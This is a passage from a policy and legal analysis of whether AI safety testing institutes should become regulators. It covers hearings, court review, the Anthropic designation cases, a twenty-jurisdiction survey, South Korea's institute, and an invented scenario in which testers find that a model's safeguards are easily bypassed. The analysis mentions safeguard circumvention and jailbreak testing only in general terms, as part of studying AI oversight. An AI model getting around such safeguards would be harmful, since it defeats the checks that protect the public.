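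The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, shows a breach of the Act.

In the Commission's competition cases, companies can also ask for an oral hearing, run by a hearing officer who works for the Commission but is not on the team investigating the case. The officer also settles disputes about access to the file and reports on whether the Commission respected the company's rights. The August regulation provides for neither a hearing nor an officer. Both would be useful in AI cases. At a hearing, a developer's engineers could go through a disputed test with the people who ran it, which is hard to do in a written reply.

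### One body that investigates and decides

Under these rules, the Commission investigates a developer and then decides whether it broke the law. European human rights law allows this if a court can fully review the decision.

The main case is *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine for price-fixing in diabetes tests. Italy's competition authority had both investigated the company and imposed the fine. The court treated the fine as a criminal penalty, which entitled the company to an independent tribunal. The authority was not one, but the court held that it was enough that the company could appeal to courts with "full jurisdiction", which could re-examine both the facts and the law and overturn the decision. One judge dissented because he thought the Italian courts had not reviewed the decision that thoroughly.

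The *Menarini* dissent identifies a weakness of combined bodies: their fairness depends on the review that follows. In *KME v. Commission*, decided a few weeks after *Menarini*, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges can't use the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the court cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals could end up paying more.

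EU judges review an order to withdraw a model more narrowly than they review a fine. They can annul the order but can't replace it with their own. When a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, they mainly check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support it. This matters because a withdrawal could easily cost a developer more than a fine.

| EU measure | When the developer can reply | What the EU courts can do |
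|---|---|---|
| Emergency measure | Possibly only afterwards | Suspend or annul it |
| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | Beforehand, normally with at least ten working days | Suspend or annul it |
| Fine | Beforehand, with at least 21 days | Cancel, reduce or increase it |

Appeals against the Commission often take years. A developer could win its case long after replacing the model, so its best chance of keeping the model on sale is to ask the court at the start to suspend the order.

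The US Supreme Court had accepted combined bodies much earlier, in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend the doctor's license. The Court unanimously held that combining the two jobs is not in itself unfair. It presumed that officials are honest, so a challenger must show a real risk that particular officials are biased or have prejudged the case. A developer would have a poor argument if it objected only that the AI agency had run the test, but a reasonable one if the agency's head had publicly declared it guilty before the hearing.

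Congress requires more separation than the Constitution does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars officials who investigate or prosecute a case from taking part in deciding it or a factually related one. They also can't advise the person who decides, except openly as a witness or lawyer (5 U.S.C. 554(d)). A tester who worked on an investigation could therefore testify about a jailbreak but could not explain it privately to the official writing the decision.

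The rule has large exceptions. It doesn't apply to an agency's top officials, who can approve an investigation and later vote on the outcome. It also applies only where another law requires a formal hearing, and it excludes decisions that rest "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". The usual example is a pilot's flight test, which is a better way than a hearing to find out whether someone can fly. An AI agency could argue that this exception covers an order based only on an evaluation, and then let its testers advise its decision-makers. That argument would be fairly weak, since experts often disagree about what an AI test shows, and a score doesn't determine how much danger is acceptable. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the separation of testers and decision-makers in an AI law.

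An American court can usually overturn an agency's decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", even if the agency held no formal hearing. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence led to its decision. An agency that regulates AI would probably lose if it ignored a developer's proof that several test tasks were faulty. It would not have to show that its test was the best available, and the judge would not rerun the test.

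### When a fine needs a jury

American agencies face a stricter limit when they seek fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the manager had a right to a jury trial in federal court. The Seventh Amendment protects that right in cases that resemble traditional lawsuits, and the SEC's claim closely resembled one for ordinary fraud.

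The Court did not overturn *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had let a workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury for breaches of detailed technical rules. Lower courts have since had to decide which of the two cases a particular fine resembles. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld a fine that aviation officials had imposed on a paint company over a leaking package, because the shipping rules were technical and had no close equivalent in traditional lawsuits.

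A few months earlier, a different appeals court, in New Orleans, had canceled a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission imposed on AT&T for failing to protect customers' location data. The court thought this failure resembled ordinary negligence. Appeals courts in New York and Washington upheld similar fines against Verizon and T-Mobile. They reasoned that a company could refuse to pay, wait for the government to sue and then get a jury trial. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases.

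For AI, the wording of a developer's duty could therefore determine whether an agency can fine it or only a court can. Lying to a tester resembles fraud, and breaking a general duty of care, as in the Senate draft, resembles negligence. A developer accused of either could probably insist on a jury. Failing to run a required test looks more like the technical breaches in *Atlas Roofing*. *Jarkesy* concerns financial penalties, so it is much less of an obstacle to an order suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by having attorneys general seek penalties in court. A combined American body could test and restrict models, but it might still need a court to impose many of its fines.

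### Showing a developer a secret test

A developer that wants to contest a test result needs to know the tasks, the instructions and tools its model received, what the model did, and how the testers scored it. An agency has good reasons to withhold much of this. The developer could train its next model on the tasks, and a task about making a pathogen could help someone make one. Other material may belong to another company or an intelligence service.

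Sometimes a developer will have no record of the test. The August regulation lets the Commission require it to switch off any logging that would record the testers' access, when necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the developer from copying the tasks, but it can leave the Commission with the only record, which the regulation does not expressly require it to keep.

One solution is to show the full test to outside lawyers and experts who promise not to share it with the developer, as the EU does with its files. They can look for faulty tasks and scoring errors. But they can't ask the developer's engineers, who usually know the model best, about a particular task without revealing it. Independent experts may also be hard to find. Under the EU rules, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, which could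 deter people who want to work in the industry.

An agency could instead disclose the tasks it relied on and never use them again. If it had 400 tasks and each disputed order used 160, it could defend two orders before it had to write more. Replacing the tasks would be expensive, and disclosing them wouldn't be safe if they contained dangerous information.

An independent second laboratory can repeat the tests without revealing the tasks to the developer. It must also check the tasks for faults, because repeating a faulty task repeats the mistake. Retesting takes time, during which either the public faces a possible danger or the developer loses sales, and the tasks could also leak from the second laboratory.

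Finally, a judge can examine secret evidence in private. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against the government, shows how this works in national security cases. The Defense Department had put DJI, a Chinese drone maker, on a list of "Chinese military companies". In the report it gave DJI, the department blacked out its entire explanation for one of the required findings. It sent the full version only to the court, as the law allows. The lower court upheld the listing without reading that version. The appeals court agreed with DJI that the public record did not support the finding and sent the case back.

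DJI won that point without seeing the secret evidence because the lower court had relied on a public record that lacked the explanation. But a judge who does read secret evidence alone hears only one side, and few judges would notice a faulty hacking task without an expert's help. British courts partly address this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded party in closed hearings. They generally can't take instructions from that party after seeing the secret evidence.

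For most AI tests, the fairest practical arrangement would probably let the developer see its own model's answers with the dangerous details removed, let its outside experts see the full tasks, and have a second laboratory repeat the test before any lasting order. Closed hearings would then be needed only for material too sensitive to show those experts.

### How far courts defer on national security

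In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic from government work and labeled it a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic had refused to drop its contract restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute was about those terms, not an evaluation of any model, but it shows how much courts will accept when a government invokes national security.

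Anthropic brought two cases because the department had used two different laws. It won the first in August, when the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, which Anthropic first saw during the lawsuit. The main risk it cited was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic can't access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government produced no evidence that it could.

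One reply from the company could have corrected the mistake, which is a strong practical argument for hearing a company before making a decision. The department had also been testing each model before using it, and the government didn't dispute that these tests would catch a hidden weakness. The department's own evaluations therefore supported Anthropic more than the designation.

A month later, Anthropic lost the second case two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority said that decisions involving "assessments of national security" call for "more deference", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,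 arguing that Congress had written the law for people who secretly sabotage or spy on government systems.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. If a model's unpredictability is enough to justify excluding it, good test results may not help a developer much, because every advanced model is somewhat unpredictable.

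In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth skipped the required notice by claiming urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", and that the majority wrongly treated this as harmless error.

That complaint is persuasive partly because three other judges of the same court were much stricter five weeks earlier. In the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a Chinese maker of laser sensors challenged its place on the military companies list. The judges ruled that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. A general appeal to national security did not excuse this failure, because the department needed a specific reason why advance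 notice would cause harm. The judges also would not assume that Hesai's reply would have made no difference.

*Hesai* also shows that, under American law, an AI test result would trigger these rights only if it did more than damage the developer's reputation. Hesai qualified because the listing also barred it from government contracts. DJI's claim to advance notice failed because it relied only on lost business, and it was still the market leader. An institute that publishes an unflattering report about a model therefore owes the developer no hearing under the Constitution, even if customers leave. The developer would have a much better claim if the report automatically disqualified the model from government use.

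On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Even if the September ruling stands, it concerns government purchasing, where governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. Judges might demand more evidence before letting an agency take a model away from everyone.

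Developers would not necessarily get the chance to contest a decision before it binds them. The export control law behind the June letter to Anthropic exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual court review for arbitrary action. If Anthropic had challenged the letter in court, it would have had to argue mainly that the order was unconstitutional or that the order fell outside the law.

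## Whether testing institutes should become regulators

A testing institute that could restrict models would have to give developers notice, show them its evidence and defend its tests in court. The British and American institutes do none of this now. Some people want to keep the institutes as they are, while others would give them a legal right of access or turn them into regulators.

### Staying out of regulation

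The British government prefers to keep its institute out of regulation. In the United States, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) urges Congress to make the American institute permanent and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts, but keep testing voluntary. It cites NIST's facial recognition testing as a precedent. Since 2017, NIST has tested algorithms that developers volunteer and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products, which gives developers a commercial reason to take part and improve.

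The comparison works less well for dangerous abilities. A buyer of facial recognition suffers if the product is inaccurate. But a company that uses an AI model to write emails loses nothing if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to pay for a safer one. Also, rankings influence buyers only if the tester can publish them.

One of the better arguments for keeping testing institutes out of regulation is that developers may tell an institute things they would hide from an enforcer. A second is that an institute can change a test as soon as its staff find a better one, while a regulator that compares scores with a legal limit has to keep its method stable long enough for developers to know what the rule requires. A third is that an institute's scientists can publish a result they are unsure about without weakening a legal case.

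Supporters also think that scientific bodies find it easier to cooperate across borders. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the institutes as a "bridge" between scientific assessment and policy. A government might well share a test method with a foreign laboratory but not with an authority that could fine its companies. But the EU's AI Office offers weak evidence that enforcement powers don't rule out cooperation. It held a technical dialogue with the American institute in July 2024, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to represent the EU at the first meeting of an international network of institutes that November. The evidence is weak because the office could not yet fine AI developers.

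### A right of access without a power to punish

By May 2024, three of the four major developers had not given the British institute the early access it requested, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). A legislature could fix this by requiring access while leaving punishment to other bodies. Stein and colleagues recommend guaranteed access for public bodies, but they also ask regulators to consider connecting test results to enforcement.

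A right of access needs a penalty for refusal, but the law could leave punishment to the courts. The institute would have to ask a court to order access, and the court could punish a developer that disobeyed.

A court can order a developer to hand over a model and its documents, but it would struggle to make an engineer mention a worrying result that the testers don't know to ask about. Compelled access therefore works best for things a statute can list, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

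### The case for joining a regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing means little without the power to block a release, and it compares AI with medicines. A drug company can't sell a new drug until a regulator accepts the evidence, so it has a strong reason to run the trials the regulator wants. An AI developer can release a model regardless of what the testers find. It can also focus its tests on performance and on problems that might embarrass it, even if other dangers matter more to the public.

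Under the proposal, the British institute and sectoral regulators could compel access to models, training data and documents, and block releases that seemed too unsafe. They would jointly test products where people use them, such as in a hospital. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggests that fees on industry may have to cover some of this. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still pressing the government on who would define "safe AI" and what powers regulators would have.

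Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence makes the power to block models harder to defend. The institute calls AI tests easy to manipulate and warns that small changes to a product can make their results misleading, so a regulator that blocks models because of these tests will sometimes be wrong. The power to block might lead developers to produce better evidence, as it has with drugs, but the regulator would have to make its early decisions with the tests available now. The complaint about access is also partly out of date, though the British institute's access is still not guaranteed.

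### Which tests a public body should run itself

A regulator does not have to run every test. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in high-risk industries tend to do more of the work themselves when:

- a failure could badly hurt outsiders;
- experts don't yet understand the risks well;
- checking a company's claims is expensive;
- the information is sensitive.

Public bodies also do more of the auditing where a few companies dominate, partly because there are fewer audits to do. Advanced AI arguably meets all these conditions.

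Stein and colleagues would still divide the work according to how much access a test needs. In a black-box test, the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test examines the model's internal workings, and a gray-box test falls in between. They want public bodies to take part directly in gray- and white-box tests for critical risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could run standard black-box tests and check a company's management and most of its security.

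Their staffing estimates scale existing American regulators to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The aviation comparison suggests 600 to 900 people, and the medical device comparison 100 to 200. The comparison with cybersecurity at nuclear plants suggests 1,250 to 2,000, although only about 40 people do that work. The range is too wide for planning a budget, but even the lowest figure is well above the 36 people Stan counted in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit.

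Stein and colleagues left enforcement out of their analysis, so their study helps a government decide which tests to run itself, but not whether the testers should also work for the body that imposes fines.

### What twenty jurisdictions have built

Most governments that have created a testing body have given it no enforcement powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers. They include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

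In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules on assessing risks, evaluating models, banning uses and reporting incidents. They used an AI model to help find and classify many of the rules, then checked each one against the original text. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. The study excluded national security rules.

| What they counted | Number | How many can enforce rules |
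|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with an evaluation body | 11 | 1, the EU |
| Jurisdictions with a named safety or evaluation institute | 10 | 0 |
| Bodies created specifically for AI | 31 | 4, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill |
| All bodies with a role in governing AI | 144 | 48%, and another 14% with limited powers |

The paper's abstract says that "almost every" evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings, while a later section says that no named institute has enforcement powers. The two statements are consistent because the EU's AI Office, which evaluates models and has enforcement powers, does not count as a named institute. The other AI-specific bodies with such powers are the proposed Kenyan body and two in the United Arab Emirates.

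The laws behind the testing are also weak. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Four of the six require an evaluation, and two of those apply to the developer of the model: one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI law. (The abstract overlooks the Korean one when it says that nowhere outside the EU has a binding duty of this kind.)

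These counts show what governments have chosen, which doesn't establish that they chose well. Formal powers can also be a poor guide to how much influence an institute has. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a Japanese institute with no formal powers might have more influence than it appears to in the table.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that the bodies outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. However, they did not measure the bodies' staff or budgets, and South Korea seems to lack capability as well.

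### South Korea: a ministry with powers and an institute without them

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act makes the science minister responsible for an AI Safety Institute that researches and analyzes risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The institute opened a month before the Act passed. It tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether users can get around their safeguards.

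The institute has no enforcement powers. The science ministry can impose fines and suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A developer whose model did badly in a test would therefore deal with scientists about the result and with ministry officials about any order.

Schwab and colleagues report that the Act's rules for the most advanced models apply only if a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, is state of the art, and meets a test for the severity of its risks. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

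The ministry has barely used its powers so far. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except for serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The law firm Shin & Kim says this grace period also covers corrective orders. The detailed rules on how developers should meet their safety duties were still a draft in August 2026, when *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), from the software industry group BSA, asked the ministry to delay them. It is too early to tell whether the ministry will act on the institute's findings, or whether developers will become less open with the institute when the grace period ends.

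The institute is also very small. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* that it has six technical evaluators and five servers for running models, two of them rented. Its budget of 8.9 billion won is about one-fourteenth of the British institute's. The British institute has about 200 employees, more than 100 of them technical staff. A ministry that relied on six evaluators would have trouble defending an order if a large developer's scientists challenged it.

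The institute is not very independent either. It belongs to a government research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and the minister responsible for it also enforces the Act and promotes the AI industry. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament, wants to amend the Act to give the institute legal independence and control of its budget and hiring. That would better protect its findings without making it a regulator.

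### One finding under four designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Tuesday 15 June. On Tuesday 1 June, government testers find that people with no laboratory training can use it to complete 35% of the steps for making a dangerous virus. The government treats anything above 20% as unacceptable. The safeguards that should block such requests are easy to get around. (The example and its figures are invented.)

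With a voluntary tester, the developer learns of the result on 1 June, and the institute probably briefs ministers and security officials. Only the developer can stop the launch. It could postpone the launch immediately, or strengthen the safeguards and ask the testers to try again. It could also launch on time, and the government could then do little more than warn the public and prepare for an attack. If the testers' advice was useful and stayed private, the developer will probably bring them its next model. But if a minister used the result to criticize the developer publicly, it may hand over the next model only a few days before launch, or not at all.

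A tester with compelled access avoids that problem. Under a rule like the one in Senators Warner and Schatz's bill, the developer would have to provide the model on 1 May, 45 days before release, so the testers might find the danger well before June. They could tell the developer and ministers immediately, but nobody outside the company could stop the launch. But the developer would know that a court might later ask why it had ignored a written warning from the government. Next time, it would hand over what the statute lists, though its engineers might not help with anything else.

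Under the third design, the institute must refer the finding to a separate regulator within two days, so the developer, the institute and the regulator all know about it by Thursday 3 June. If the regulator gives the ten working days' notice that EU law normally requires, the notice period ends on 17 June, two days after the launch. The regulator would therefore need an emergency power to act in time. Its staff would also need time to understand a test they hadn't run, but with the testers' help they could perhaps pause the launch by Monday 7 June. Next time, the developer has a good reason to run the virus test itself and repair the safeguards early. It also has a reason to keep quiet about problems that the required tests would miss, unless the regulator reliably reduces penalties for companies that report them.

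A combined body could issue an emergency order on 2 June, because its own staff ran the test. Without an emergency power, it would be nearly as constrained as the separate regulator, because even a notice period starting on 1 June would last until launch day. Combining the two roles saves about five days but removes an outside check on the evidence. If the body's copy of the model had a fault like the one in the British institute's copy of GPT-5.5, its managers would have to doubt their own colleagues' work to notice. Next time, the developer would probably repair the model earlier, as it would with a separate regulator, and send lawyers to conversations that engineers used to have alone. It might also launch first in countries where the body has no authority.

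In this example, an emergency power and early access matter more than the number of bodies. The five days would matter much more if the model were already public and people were misusing it. A legislature could also give the emergency power to a minister and keep the institute as a tester to which developers must give access, though the minister might give in to political pressure to use the power or not to use it.

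### Turning an existing institute into a regulator

People who joined an institute to do research may not want to keep case records, testify in court or wait for lawyers to approve a paper. In France, uncertainty about the nuclear merger led some experts to leave. A regulator can still employ mostly scientists. Stein and colleagues estimate that technical staff make up 70% to 90% of the American offices that audit aircraft and medical devices, but those people knew they were joining a regulator. A large institute could hire investigators from outside and let its researchers choose whether to work on cases, while an institute with six evaluators would need all of them to do both jobs.

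The institutes have also promised developers confidentiality, and OpenAI shared internal material with British testers who had no power to fine it. Parliament could pass a law overriding these agreements, but developers would then have less reason to trust any later promise, including a new limit on how the regulator uses what they share. It would be safer to keep the existing terms for material already shared and publish new terms before the first compulsory test. The British and American institutes have tested some models together, so the two governments would have to agree on what a new British regulator could do with the joint results.

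Parliament could easily ban the use of past results as evidence, but the ban would be hard to apply because testers remember how they defeated a safeguard. If that knowledge lets them defeat the next version in an hour, the new result derives partly from the old one. A ban that also covered derived information, as the one in American aviation does, could stop an AI regulator from pursuing any weakness its staff had seen before, even one the developer had never repaired.

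A legislature could instead set a date about a year ahead for enforcement to begin. Until then, developers could repair or report known weaknesses without a penalty. Afterwards, the regulator could test any model still on sale and use the new results in enforcement, even if its staff already knew which weaknesses to look for. Earlier results could still support an urgent order to protect the public, but not a fine.
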